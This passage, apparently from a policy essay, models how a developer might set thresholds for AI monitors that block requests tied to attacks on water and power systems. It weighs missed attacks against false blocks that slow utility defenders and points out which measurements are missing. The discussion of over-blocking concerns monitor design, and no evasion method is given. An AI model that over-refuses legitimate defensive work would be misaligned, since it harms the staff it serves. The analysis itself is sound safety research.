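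The cost of a miss is not the full damage from an attack, because the attacker might fail anyway or get the same help elsewhere. If *H* is the damage from a successful attack and *a* is the amount by which a block reduces the chance of success, then

*C*(miss) = *a* · *H*

If a successful attack on a utility would cost $10 million, a block that reduces the chance of success by one in a thousand is worth $10,000. If a false positive takes up an hour of an engineer's time, at a cost of $100, the ratio of the block's value to that cost is 100, and none of the three thresholds is worth using in the second case. If the block reduces the chance by one in ten, the ratio is 10,000 and the threshold of 0.9 is worth using. Talos's argument about unrestricted models amounts to a claim that *a* is small, while the developers emphasise in reply that *H* is large.

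*C*(false) varies just as much. An hour lost in a routine review costs an hour's wages, but an hour lost while an intruder is moving towards the pumps could contribute to the damage the monitor is meant to prevent. Falling back to a weaker model lowers *C*(false) but also helps attackers, so it improves the ratio only if the weaker model is more useful for defence than for attack.

Hardly any of these quantities have published measurements for infrastructure attacks. Developers have measured overall flag rates and some running costs, but they have not published how many requests in real traffic are part of attacks on water or power systems, how many of those their monitors miss, or how often they wrongly block utility staff. Nobody seems to have measured how much one block reduces an attacker's chance of success, or how much a blocked request harms defenders during an incident. The only estimates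 of *H* are scenarios and figures from a few past attacks, which may be of little use for predicting the next one.

Some of the missing figures would be fairly easy to get. A developer could run recorded questions from defence exercises at utilities through its current monitor, count the false positives, and time how long each one delays the defenders. The number of attacks is harder to estimate, because nobody can count the ones that went unnoticed. Until better figures exist, a developer could at least publish the ratio its threshold implies. In the case with ten prohibited requests in a million, choosing a threshold of 0.5 means judging one missed request to be as bad as between 10,200 and 91,800 wrongly blocked ones.
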